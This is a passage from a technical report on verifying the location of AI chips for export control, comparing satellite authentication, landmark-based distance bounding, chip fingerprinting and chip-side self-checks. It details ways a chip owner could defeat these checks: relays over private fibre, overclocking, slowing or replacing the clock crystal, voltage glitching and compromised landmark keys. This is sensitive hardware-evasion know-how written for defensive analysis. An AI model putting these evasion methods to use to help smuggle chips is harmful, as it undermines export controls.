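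The delay would show up against an independent clock. Suppose that the manufacturer seals a clock into the chip, sets it correctly and never lets satellite signals adjust it. Forwarded signals would then be visibly late, but only while the clock stays accurate enough. A clock that drifts by one part in a million is itself wrong by 20 milliseconds after

0.020 ÷ 0.000001 = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 hours.

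From then on, the chip cannot distinguish a late signal from a fast clock. A better clock can reveal a given delay for longer, but a faster line shortens the delay that the clock has to detect. The table shows how long the clock's possible error takes to grow as large as the delay. The second and third delays are the shortest that the speed of light allows from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and over the 100 km from Gdansk to Kaliningrad, respectively.

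| Clock drift | 20 ms delay | 8.3 ms delay (2,500 km) | 0.33 ms delay (100 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in a million | 5.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 5.6 minutes |
| One part in 100 million | 23 days | 10 days | 9 hours |
| One part in a billion | 230 days | 96 days | 4 days |

A very good clock could therefore be used to guard a long border for months. Like the motion sensors, it would need constant power and a trusted starting point. It would also be useless without authenticated ranging, because an attacker can forge an unprotected signal and make the forgery arrive on time.

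The receiver's clock eventually needs resetting, and satellites cannot do it. In *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024) conclude that a receiver of authenticated signals needs, among other things, recurring two-way contact with a time source outside the satellite system. (TESLA is the method of late key release that OSNMA uses.) They imagine cars checking their clocks online and aircraft carrying low-drift clocks that technicians check during maintenance. If a check fails because someone blocks the messages, the only response they consider provably safe is for the receiver to fail closed.

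Anderson and colleagues want to stop forged data, so their clock only has to be accurate to within seconds. To catch a forwarded signal, a clock must be accurate to within milliseconds, and an ordinary reset over the internet may not be that accurate. They show that when an opponent can delay the messages, a reset narrows the clock's error only to a window as wide as the round-trip time, which they put at around 100 milliseconds in typical use, five times the delay in the example. To get a window of 8 milliseconds, the chip would need a time server no more than 1,200 km away, and an exchange that quick would itself prove that the server was within that distance. The satellite receiver would then add little to a country rule.

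### Where a satellite receiver still helps

If the owner is honest, none of these attacks matters, and a satellite receiver is hard to improve on. IAPS reports that satellite positioning is accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for methods that time network messages. A company with many sites could use satellite receivers to find a server that a contractor had delivered to the wrong building.

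Authentication also makes cheating harder. An owner who has to forward genuine signals needs an antenna in an approved country and a permanent line to the chips, and investigators might find either one. This is only a modest obstacle, though, because one antenna can serve any number of chips, which would make the cost per chip very small.

The argument for a satellite receiver is stronger if someone seals and inspects it, as happens with tachographs in trucks. A tachograph records driving and rest times, which some drivers and hauliers would like to falsify. According to the Service Centre, every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 has had to carry one that supports OSNMA. Approved workshops also seal the devices and recheck them periodically, and a project called PATROL combined OSNMA with other anti-spoofing techniques in a tachograph.

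A data centre could copy this arrangement. An inspector could follow the cable from the antenna on the roof to the rack, seal both ends and check the seals later. Between visits, the receiver would give useful evidence that the equipment had not moved. But this evidence would be only as reliable as the seals, including whatever seal prevents the owner from moving the chip without the receiver.

### Other one-way broadcasts

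A chip could also listen to transmitters on the ground, such as mobile-phone masts, land-based navigation systems like LORAN, and time stations like Germany's DCF77. Some of these signals are much stronger than those from navigation satellites and reach further into buildings, so they would be easier to receive. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* presents communications satellites and phone masts as a remedy for jamming, where someone blocks the signals that a ship wants to receive. That remedy would not stop a chip's owner from forwarding signals to the chip, because a stronger broadcast is just as easy to forward.

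Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, prove a result that covers all of these systems. When a one-way signal arrives, the receiver can compare the time of sending with the time on its own clock. The difference is

travel time + added delay + clock error,

and the receiver observes only the sum. In their model the receiver already knows where it is, so it can calculate the travel time and subtract it. Even then it cannot separate the added delay from the clock error without some further assumption, such as a limit on the clock's drift. A chip that is trying to find out where it is has even less to go on. Cryptography can stop weaker attacks but does not remove this ambiguity.

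Narula and Humphreys conclude that detecting such a delay requires measuring a round trip, although that alone does not guarantee security. The round trip could involve a mast or satellite if the chip could transmit back to it. IAPS raises the possibility of using dedicated satellite dishes at data centres for this purpose, but knows of no system that works that way.

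## What does a timed exchange with a known server prove?

Measuring a round trip avoids the trouble with clocks, because one clock does all the timing. Suppose that a regulator keeps a trusted server at a known address in Singapore. Engineers call such a server a landmark. To measure how far away an AI chip is, the landmark goes through three steps:

1. It generates a nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the chip.
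2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark notes when the signature arrives and checks it with the chip's public key.

The measurement does not use the chip's clock, so the owner gains nothing by setting it wrong. The landmark's clock does not need the correct time of day, because it only measures an interval of a few milliseconds. An ordinary quartz clock does that with an error well under a microsecond.

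### From a delay to a distance

Let *d* be the distance between the landmark and the chip, *t* the time from sending the nonce to receiving the signature, and *p* the time the chip spends on signing. The messages cover the distance *d* twice. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, whose speed is *c*, so the journey takes at least 2*d*/*c*. Therefore

*t* ≥ 2*d*/*c* + *p*, which gives *d* ≤ *c*(*t* − *p*)/2.

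Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds about 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

If the round-trip travel time is 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary glass fibre, at 200 km per millisecond, which raises the minimum to 26 milliseconds. Real replies take longer because cables bend and routers delay traffic.

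### The time the chip needs to answer

If the designers overestimate the processing time *p*, the owner can keep the chip farther away than they calculate. Suppose they allow 5 milliseconds for signing, and a reply arrives after 7. That leaves 2 milliseconds for travel, which would put the chip within 300 km of the server. But if the owner has made the chip sign in 1 millisecond, perhaps by running it faster than its rated speed, the messages had 6 milliseconds to travel and the chip could be 900 km away.

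It is safest to subtract only the delay that no owner could eliminate, or to subtract nothing. Even with nothing subtracted, a reply after 7 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,050 km of Singapore, which rules out Shenzhen.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a neater solution in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), the paper that gave the method its name. They wanted to stop relays between identification devices, such as a crooked shop that secretly connects a customer's card to a till somewhere else. Their protocol moves the slow cryptography out of the timed part:

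1. The device picks a string of secret random bits and sends the verifier a commitment, a scrambled value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The device immediately answers 0 if it matches the next secret bit and 1 if it differs, and the verifier times the answer.
3. They repeat this for every bit in the string.
4. The device reveals its secret bits and signs the whole exchange, taking as long as it likes.

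An impostor close to the verifier has to guess each bit, because the real device is too far away to supply it in time. The chance of guessing 20 bits correctly is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Comparing two bits takes nanoseconds, so *p* is close to zero. Over the internet, a landmark could send all its bits in one message, so *p* would be only the time the server needs to handle a packet.

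In a known attack on this protocol, a dishonest device gives its secret bits to an accomplice near the verifier. The accomplice answers quickly, and the device then signs the exchange from far away. An AI chip's owner may be dishonest, but the chip runs the manufacturer's firmware. As long as the chip keeps the bits inside until the timed part is over, the owner cannot give them to an accomplice.

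### The choice of speed

The bound also depends on how fast the designers assume messages travel. Assuming a lower speed gives a smaller circle, but a well-equipped owner may be able to send messages faster than assumed. *Location Verification on the Internet*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, cites an estimate that internet traffic typically travels at four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum. The table compares the three assumptions.

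| Assumed speed | Distance allowed per millisecond of round trip | Bound for a 10 ms reply | Link that would exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 150 km | 1,500 km | None |
| Light in ordinary fibre | 100 km | 1,000 km | Microwave or laser |
| Typical internet traffic | 67 km | 670 km | Private fibre on a direct route |

Private fibre is easy to obtain because telecom companies rent out unused strands, known as dark fibre. IAPS estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a line from Gdansk to Kaliningrad would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Light travels at the same speed in dark fibre as in any other fibre, so renting a strand defeats only the assumption in the bottom row of the table. Defeating the assumption in the middle row takes something like a chain of microwave towers, which some share traders already use. IAPS considers this much harder, partly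 because converting the signal between fibre and radio adds delay.

The speed of light in a vacuum gives the only distance bound that no owner can beat, but that bound can be too loose to clear an honest owner. IAPS illustrates its method with a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. The average one-way time between data centres in the two cities was 4.665 milliseconds, which gives a bound of 933 km at the speed of light in fibre. IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same time gives about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the measurement could no longer show that the chip was outside China. From some experiments with real network times, IAPS expects that the vacuum bound would often fail to clear honest owners' chips, perhaps more than half the time.

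That failure rate depends heavily on where the landmarks are. Tokyo is more than 1,000 km from any part of China, so a landmark there could accept a round trip of up to about 7 milliseconds, even assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A server across town normally answers much faster than that.

### Why a slow answer proves nothing

The chip's owner can delay a reply, and congestion and detours can delay it further, but nothing can make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. For example, IAPS reports that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, while the one from Seoul to Bratislava, roughly nine times as far away, took about 349.

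A landmark in Shenzhen could not show that a chip was absent from Shenzhen, because a chip in the same building could wait 20 milliseconds before every answer and appear to be as far away as Singapore. Alpay and Alpay (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, and say that enforcement needs honest landmarks close to the chip. The rule "do not run in China" therefore has to become "run only near an approved landmark", and every approved landmark has to be far enough from China that a chip near it cannot be in China.

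AI Frontiers suggests that a slow answer could at least alert the authorities, since the chip might then be almost anywhere. But this signal is weak because, as IAPS points out, it would be very difficult to tell whether a vague result came from cheating or ordinary network trouble.

Some location systems treat slow replies as evidence of distance because they estimate the chip's most likely position rather than set a limit on its distance. An owner can shift that estimate south by delaying replies to northern landmarks more than replies to southern ones. IAPS cites 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues that moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In a system that only sets distance limits, the same delays enlarge some of the circles, but the chip's true position stays inside all of them.

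Delays can only lengthen the measured time, so a landmark can also reduce the error by repeating the measurement and keeping the fastest reply. A later technical outline from IAPS has each landmark do this with about 20 measurements. Keeping the fastest reply is safe because every valid reply takes at least 2*d*/*c*, while averaging would include delays unrelated to distance.

### How much room a relay has

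Network delays vary from moment to moment, which engineers call jitter. The landmark must allow for this variation or it will reject chips whose reported locations are correct, but the allowance also lets a dishonest owner keep a chip somewhat farther away than reported.

Suppose that honest chips in Kuala Lumpur answer the Singapore landmark in 6 milliseconds when the network is quiet and in 10 when it is busy. The landmark therefore accepts anything up to 10. An owner installs a small relay box in Kuala Lumpur, moves the chip elsewhere and connects the two by private fibre. When the network is quiet, the box can forward the nonce to the chip and wait up to 4 extra milliseconds for the signature. The messages have to go there and back at 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be

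200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km

from Kuala Lumpur. Each spare millisecond gives the relay 100 km of fibre, or 150 km of a link at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. Keeping only the fastest of 20 replies helps here as well, because honest chips then rarely need the full allowance and the landmark can lower its limit.

Whatever relay or other equipment the owner uses, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore. Sanya, on the southern coast of China's Hainan island, is about 2,000 km away. The owner could move the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Sumatra or southern Thailand and still reply in time, but could not do so from Sanya or Shenzhen. The undetected moves do not matter if export rules treat Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand alike.

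A single spare millisecond is enough for a fibre relay to reach from Gdansk across the border to Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. To exclude Kaliningrad at vacuum speed, a landmark in Gdansk would have to accept only replies that arrive in less than 0.67 milliseconds, including the time for signing and for passing through the host. The landmark would have to be so close to the chip that almost nothing could slow down an honest reply, and a better estimate of the average delay would not help.

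### Several landmarks

With several landmarks, each distance bound defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. An extra honest landmark can shrink this area but never enlarge it.

Alpay and Alpay tried this on rented machines with Nvidia processors, using public measurement servers. They first timed replies from 30 servers to a machine supposedly in Sofia, Bulgaria. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

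They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, called probes, in homes, offices and data centres. For a machine with a B200 chip, 168 probes narrowed the location to within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that probe. For a machine with an older V100 chip, the nearest useful probe gave a limit of 298 km, and the final result was 270 km. All these figures assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. At vacuum speed, the 79 km limit would grow to about 118 km, too wide to separate Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

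One probe in the B200 test reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible given how far away its registered location was. The researchers discarded the measurement. The register probably had the wrong location for the probe. A regulator could not discard such a reading as easily, because a landmark recorded in the wrong place can make a chip appear to be in a country where it is not.

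Attackers can also hack landmarks. IAPS cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the result by about 700 km. It also warns that landmarks inside China would be within physical reach of the Chinese military. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that tolerates some dishonest landmarks. For each compass direction, every landmark's measurement limits how far the machine can be from its claimed position. If up to a tenth of the landmarks might be dishonest, the system ignores the tightest tenth of these limits in each direction and uses the next tightest. Dishonest landmarks then cannot falsely shrink the area where the machine could be, but the system also discards the most precise honest measurements.

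With 450 landmarks, Sheng and colleagues located about 45% of honest machines to within 100 km and about 95% to within 1,000 km. IAPS's technical outline recommends their method for AI chips and puts its precision at around 100 km in the United States, although fewer than half of the machines were located that precisely. An error of 1,000 km is tolerable for a chip in Singapore or Sydney, but it could place a chip in China when it is in Seoul, or in Russia when it is in Gdansk.

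The method also relies on a weaker kind of bound, a curve that converts each delay into a maximum distance. The curve is based on delays measured between the landmarks. In IAPS's version, about 5% of landmark pairs are farther apart than the curve allows, even though nobody is cheating. An owner with a good private line could deliberately place a chip beyond the curve's maximum distance.

### Testing whether a computer is inside a triangle

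Abdou and colleagues studied a slightly different problem: how to check whether a visitor is inside a permitted region, as a gambling website may need to do. Their method, client presence verification, uses three servers that form a triangle around the visitor's claimed position.

Three servers can test whether a visitor is inside the triangle between them by comparing areas. If a point is inside a triangle, lines from the point to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones with the same total area. If the point is outside, the three triangles have a larger total area than the original. The visitor's browser forwards signed timestamps to all three servers, whose clocks agree to the nearest millisecond. The servers then calculate the areas using delays in place of distances and check whether they match closely enough. Abdou and colleagues prove that, in the ideal geometry, adding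 delay cannot make an outside point appear to be inside the triangle.

In April 2013, researchers tested the method on about 80 research computers in the United States and Canada. These formed 34 triangles, the smallest about the size of Maryland and the largest about the size of Spain. In 146 trials the computer was inside the triangle, and in 2,301 it falsely claimed to be. The method rejected 12.3% of the true claims and accepted 9% of the false ones. Many of the mistakes involved computers near the edge of a triangle. When the researchers excluded true claims from computers closer to an edge than a tenth of that edge's length, false rejections fell to 2% and false acceptances to 1.1%. One or two minutes of measurements gave about the same accuracy.

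These rates make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers set the tolerances for each triangle knowing which computers were inside, and the computers outside made false claims but did not otherwise try to cheat. The edges also matter more for countries than the lower rates suggest, since smugglers can choose a site near a border. Overlapping triangles can cover a border more closely, but only with enough trusted servers in the right places.

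Client presence verification also does not identify the visitor's computer. Its designers wanted it to work in any browser, without a secret key. An accomplice inside the triangle could therefore run the program on a laptop, and the servers would correctly conclude that a computer was there. That result would be useless for enforcing an export rule, because it would not show where the chip was.

### Why landmarks cannot do without a key

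The device needs a secret key however the landmarks are arranged. Chandran and colleagues proved in 2009 that timed messages alone cannot verify the position of a device that has no secret if several cheaters work together.

For example, two radio stations at opposite ends of a 600 km road are used to check that a car is at the 300 km mark. The western station sends a random number *x* and the eastern station a random number *y*. Both reach the middle after 1 millisecond. An honest car combines them by a publicly known formula and immediately sends the result in both directions, so each station receives it 2 milliseconds after sending its number.

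Now suppose that there is no car at the 300 km mark, but that two cheats are waiting at the 200 km and 400 km marks:

- After 0.67 milliseconds, *x* reaches the western cheat and *y* reaches the eastern one. Each keeps a copy and forwards the number to the other.
- After 1.33 milliseconds, each cheat has both numbers and can calculate the result. An honest answer from the middle would be passing them at this very moment.
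- After 2 milliseconds, each station receives the correct result, exactly on time.

More stations or a more complicated formula would not help, because the cheats can surround the empty spot, share everything they receive, and calculate whatever an honest device could.

A secret key inside one chip removes that last assumption. The cheats can still share the nonce, but only the chip can sign it. The nonce takes at least *d*/*c* to travel from the landmark to the chip. The signature cannot exist before then, and it takes at least another *d*/*c* to reach the landmark. Relays cannot shorten either trip, because no route is shorter than a straight line. So *t* ≥ 2*d*/*c* holds for every landmark, however many cheats are helping.

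The exchange locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key is in that chip and nowhere else. A laptop in Kuala Lumpur with a copy of the key could answer every challenge in time while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

A careless design could cause the same problem without any theft. An AI chip normally has no internet connection of its own, so IAPS's technical outline lets the host run the exchange, but requires that the host only pass on messages the chip has signed. If the chip signed once to open the connection, and the host then answered the timed challenges with a temporary key, the landmark would measure the distance to the host, and the chip could be on another continent. Every timed answer must therefore depend on a secret that stays inside the chip.

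### Fingerprints instead of keys

Sources disagree about how hard it is to copy a chip's key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is part of the chip and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel reply that such tools exist, citing ion beams and laser microscopes that researchers have used to attack other chips. They also note that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. An owner with thousands of chips might consider the effort worthwhile.

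One proposal is to identify the chip by its physical quirks, since no two chips are made exactly alike. A program has more than a hundred of the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed depends on tiny differences in their speed. A random number, called a seed, sets a pattern of delays in the race, so each seed gives a different result. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many seeds before selling it. Later, a landmark server would send the chip one of these seeds, time the answer and compare it with the record.

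Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 chips, with 2 seeds and 10 runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in total. They used 8 of each set of 10 runs as the factory record and checked the other 2 against it. The closest match in the records was the right chip 98.8% of the time with one run and 100% with the better of two runs. The 95% confidence interval for the two-run result goes down to 98.5%.

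These are good results for a first attempt, but the test always picked the closest match among 24 known chips. It did not measure how often an unknown chip, or a program imitating the right chip, would pass. Tee and Happel also did not show that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. Moving a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen adds about 23 milliseconds to the round trip over fibre, or 0.8% of the run time. An owner who made the program run 1% faster could hide the whole move. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way to gain time. The method could usefully bound a distance only if the run were far shorter or almost impossible to speed up.

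Making the factory record would also take time. A chip that answered one challenge a day for five years would need about 1,800 unused seeds. At 8 runs per seed, recording them would occupy the chip for about 12 hours before sale.

Timing a quick signature and checking the fingerprint separately, without a time limit, would not work against a copied key. A laptop in Kuala Lumpur could supply the quick signature, and the chip in Shenzhen could supply the fingerprint later. Alpay and Alpay's system has the same gap. They fingerprint a chip by how long its parts take to reach different areas of memory, and argue that this defeats relays because another chip cannot reproduce the pattern. But their experiment used probes to time the host's network connection and measured the fingerprint separately, so a relay could answer the probes in one country and forward a genuine fingerprint from another.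 Their fingerprint test also compared only two chips, of different models, which is easier than telling 24 H200s apart.

### The H100 prototype and the cost of landmarks

Avellar and Grunewald describe a successful but "rudimentary" prototype of a timed exchange with an AI chip, Nvidia's H100. The prototype's landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs in Google's data centres, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Neither account gives any timings or distances, so the prototype is evidence that existing hardware can take part in the exchange, but not that it can do so accurately. Nvidia has since built optional software that uses delays to indicate a chip's country, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

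Renting landmarks is cheap and quick, but a Cloud Run customer chooses a region rather than a particular machine, so the landmark's position is only as certain as Google's description of the region. This is good enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. For a border like the one near Gdansk, a regulator would want its own machine in a building it had inspected.

Published cost estimates seem to disagree. In 2024 IAPS estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, citing that study, give less than $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark figure is not in the 2024 study, but it matches a different IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

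The two estimates describe networks of different sizes. The 2024 study estimated that several dozen landmarks would be needed at most, and very tentatively put the cost of each at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. For 40 landmarks over three years, that is $300,000 to $900,000, consistent with the total of under $1 million. The later estimate has several times as many landmarks and a budget at least three times as large for each.

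The smaller network may be enough to show that chips in places like Singapore, Sydney or Toronto are not in China. The larger network is closer in size to the 450 landmarks of Sheng and colleagues, so it is a better guide to the cost of a worldwide system that has to work near borders. The larger network's upper figure of $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the hardware, since it would buy only about 44 servers at the price Earthmade's owner paid in 2024.

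## Can a chip check its own distance without reporting its location?

When a landmark times a chip, the landmark's operator finds out which chip answered and roughly how far away it is. A rule that the chip applies by itself does not need anyone else to know this, so the two can swap roles:

1. The chip generates a nonce, starts a counter and sends the nonce to the landmark.
2. The landmark signs the nonce with its secret key and returns the signature.
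3. The chip stops the counter and checks the signature with the landmark's public key, which the manufacturer stored in the firmware.
4. If the signature is valid and arrived within the time limit, the chip runs. Otherwise it refuses.

The distance bound is the same as before, so a valid signature within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 km of the landmark. Signing time is less of a problem because the landmark now signs instead of the chip. An ordinary server can sign in well under a millisecond, and the owner cannot speed up the signing. The chip checks the signature after its counter has stopped.

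*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip could contact a landmark without identifying itself and work out its own location without revealing it. The chip's request to the landmark would contain no serial number or signature from the chip.

### What the landmark's operator can learn

The landmark needs a return address for its reply, so its operator sees a network address, usually that of the host or the data centre's gateway. The operator can often look up the country from that address. The chip's owner can hide the address by routing traffic through another machine, but using a distant one would make the reply late.

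The type of connection determines whether the operator can also measure the distance. Most internet traffic uses a method called TCP, which begins with three messages: the caller asks to connect, the server agrees, and the caller confirms. The server can time the gap between its own message and the confirmation, which gives the round-trip time to the machine at the other end. UDP, a simpler method, allows a single request and a single reply. The landmark sends the last message in that exchange, so it has no response to time. Its operator could send a test message to the address later, but the owner's firewall can drop it.

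The number of requests can also reveal how many chips a site has. If 10,000 chips at a site each check once a day, the landmark receives 10,000 requests a day from there. The owner's gateway could avoid this by collecting many nonces, computing a single hash (a short fingerprint of the data) from them and asking the landmark to sign the hash. This doesn't weaken the check, because nobody can compute the hash before the nonces exist. The gateway only has to give each chip enough information to confirm that the hash includes its nonce.

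Hashing can also prevent hidden messages from reaching the landmark. In *Interim Report*, an earlier account of the same design, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) promise that a chip would never "phone home" without the owner's permission and review. But an owner inspecting a nonce cannot tell it from an encrypted serial number, because both look like random digits. If the gateway mixes its own random number into the hash, the landmark cannot read any message hidden in the nonce.

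### What the owner must not control

When a landmark does the timing, the check depends on the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting that key the main security issue. The reversed check, in which the chip does the timing, uses the landmark's public key instead of the chip's key. Anyone may read the public key, but the owner must not be able to replace the chip's copy of it, or a server in Shenzhen could sign the nonces with a key of the owner's choosing.

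The landmark's key is now the most important secret to protect. A stolen chip key compromises one chip, but an owner with a stolen landmark key could set up an imitation landmark next to thousands of chips, and all of them would pass until a firmware update revoked the key. Petrie and colleagues mention that a landmark could itself be one of their protected devices, which would make its key harder to steal.

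The chip also needs a random-number generator whose output the owner cannot predict. Otherwise the owner could get tomorrow's nonces signed today, store the signatures on a disk in Shenzhen, and deliver them from there. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same project, lists a secure random-number generator, a reliable clock, and firmware that accepts only authorised updates among the requirements.

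The last step is a yes-or-no decision inside the chip, which the owner may attack directly. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply so that a processor skips or garbles an instruction. If the chip skips the comparison with the time limit, it will run anywhere. *Technical Options* describes a common defence, which is to repeat important steps several times so that one glitch is not enough. If a regulator receives the measurements instead, the chip makes no such decision for the owner to attack.

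### A stopwatch in the owner's building

The biggest difference is where the clock is. When the chip, rather than the landmark, times the delay, the clock is in the owner's building. Sheng and colleagues point out that a dishonest timer can make a delay look shorter, which a dishonest machine cannot do when someone else is timing it.

Suppose that a chip is approved for Singapore and accepts replies within 5 milliseconds. The owner takes it to Shenzhen, where the round trip over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the chip's clock runs *k* times too slow, the chip measures 26/*k* milliseconds and accepts the reply when

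26/*k* ≤ 5, which means *k* ≥ 5.2.

A clock running 5.2 times too slow therefore makes a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. If the link carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip takes 17 milliseconds, and a clock running 3.4 times too slow is enough. The owner could also stop the clock for 21 milliseconds while the chip waits for the reply, and in every case the signature would still be genuine.

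The owner loses almost no computing time to the attack. The nonce passes through the host, so the owner knows when each check begins and can restore the normal speed as soon as it ends. Because the slowdowns are so brief, comparing the chip's clock with internet time once an hour would not expose the attack. The clock would be about 20 milliseconds behind, which ordinary network delays could explain.

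The chip cannot rely on its host's clock to measure distance. *Aurora* (2018), a design for giving protected programs a trustworthy time on an untrusted computer, notes that a malicious operating system can control the hardware timers and clock. *simTPM* (2019) avoids this problem in phones by putting a security module on the SIM card. The module's clock signal comes from the phone's radio processor, so apps and the phone's operating system cannot change its speed. This protects against hostile software, but an AI chip's owner can also rewire the circuit board.

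Many processors take their timing from a quartz crystal on the board. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a review of clock security, describes how someone with physical access could change the crystal's frequency by shining a laser on it, leaving no digital trace. To slow the clock fivefold, it would probably be easier to replace the crystal with a signal generator that runs at a fifth of the frequency.

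### Clocks that are hard to slow down

The chip could instead use an oscillator inside its own package. The simplest is a ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of circuits that each reverse the signal, so the loop keeps switching between 0 and 1. It needs no outside crystal, but its speed depends on voltage and temperature, and the owner supplies the power and cooling.

Fortunately, the clock does not have to be very accurate. If the designers can guarantee that it never runs more than *k* times too slow, the greatest possible distance grows by the same factor:

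| Greatest slowdown of the clock | Bound for a 5 ms limit |
|---|---|
| None | 750 km |
| 1.1 times | 825 km |
| 2 times | 1,500 km |
| 5.2 times | 3,900 km |

Even if the owner could slow the clock by half, a chip anywhere in China, including Sanya, would still fail the check. The clock can be much less accurate than one used to detect forwarded satellite signals, because it only has to measure a few milliseconds and an error of 10% is tolerable. Near Kaliningrad, where the limit is only 0.67 milliseconds, the designers would have to lower it to about 0.6 to allow for the same error.

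The chip could also compare the board's crystal with the ring oscillator while it waits. The crystal normally ticks a known number of times for every thousand cycles of the oscillator, so a fivefold change in that ratio would show that someone has interfered with one of the two clocks. The owner would then have to slow both equally without crashing the chip, perhaps by lowering the voltage along with the crystal's frequency. A voltage sensor, or a second oscillator that responds differently to voltage, would make this harder, but finding out how much harder would require attacks on real hardware.

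Petrie and colleagues propose a sturdier solution, an enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and its other components that erases the chip's secrets when it detects tampering. A crystal inside the enclosure would be out of the owner's reach. Secure enclosures protect small security processors today, but adapting them to AI chips means removing far more heat. The *Interim Report* describes this adaptation as feasible but expresses less certainty about whether a state could break into the enclosure.

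### Letting the landmark keep the time

A variation on this design does not need a trusted stopwatch in the chip:

1. The chip creates a pair of keys for this check only and sends the public one to the landmark.
2. The landmark sends back a nonce and starts its own timer.
3. The chip signs the nonce with the temporary secret key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark stops its timer and sends the chip a signed statement that the holder of this temporary key answered in, say, 4 milliseconds.
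5. The chip checks that the statement refers to the key it has just created, compares the time with the limit, and runs or refuses.

The temporary secret key never leaves the chip, so the 4 milliseconds limit how far away the chip can be, however slow its own clock is. The landmark's operator learns how far away the device could be, but not its serial number. The measurement is therefore more reliable but less private.

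A chip can regain some of that privacy. Petrie and colleagues note that it could delay its answers until the measurement only just confirms that it is in the permitted region. If the limit is 10 milliseconds, a chip that could answer in 4 might wait until 9. The measurement then shows only that the chip is within 1,350 km, rather than within 600 km.

The table compares the three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the landmark's operator learns | What the owner must not control |
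|---|---|---|
| Landmark times the chip and reports the result | The chip's identity and greatest distance | The chip's permanent secret key |
| Chip times the landmark and applies the rule | A network address and the time of the request | The chip's decision logic, random numbers and clock |
| Landmark times an unnamed chip, which applies the rule | A network address and a greatest distance | The chip's decision logic and temporary key |

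### How far the proposals go

The idea that a chip could determine its own location and restrict itself is easy to find in the literature, but usually only in outline. O'Gara and colleagues give it one sentence, then describe systems in which landmarks time the chip. Petrie and colleagues go further, proposing a small "guarantee processor" that controls the data going into and out of the AI chip and could put the chip into a restricted mode if no trusted landmark confirms an allowed location. Their description is a few paragraphs in an appendix that also covers many other rules, and it does not specify the message format, the oscillator or the permitted clock error.

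Work on prototypes has focused on functions other than location checks. The *Interim Report* describes an effort to build a demonstration version of the guarantee processor from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The report says this version would not meet all the security requirements. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures power use, which can help identify what a chip is computing but not where it is.

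The 5G system from Rajaraman and colleagues is the most detailed design for stopping a chip that is in the wrong place, though the researchers have only simulated it. A computer outside the data centre does the timing and sends the chip a short-lived permission after each successful check. The system does not keep the location private, because every reply from the chip contains its identity and the mobile cell it is using, which the outside computer compares with the phone company's records. The only local part of the enforcement is a circuit in the chip's package that halts the computing.

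### Proving only that the chip is in the permitted region

Sometimes an owner wants to show a regulator or a customer that a chip is in a permitted country without revealing its city. After checking its distance, the chip can put an ordinary signature on the statement "this device is in an allowable area", and the owner decides whether to pass it on. The chip signs with its permanent secret key, so attackers again have a reason to extract that key.

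A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a chip could commit cryptographically to its coordinates without revealing them, then prove that the hidden coordinates are inside Malaysia's borders. Like a signature, the proof does not show that the coordinates are correct, so a proof based on spoofed satellite signals would still be valid.

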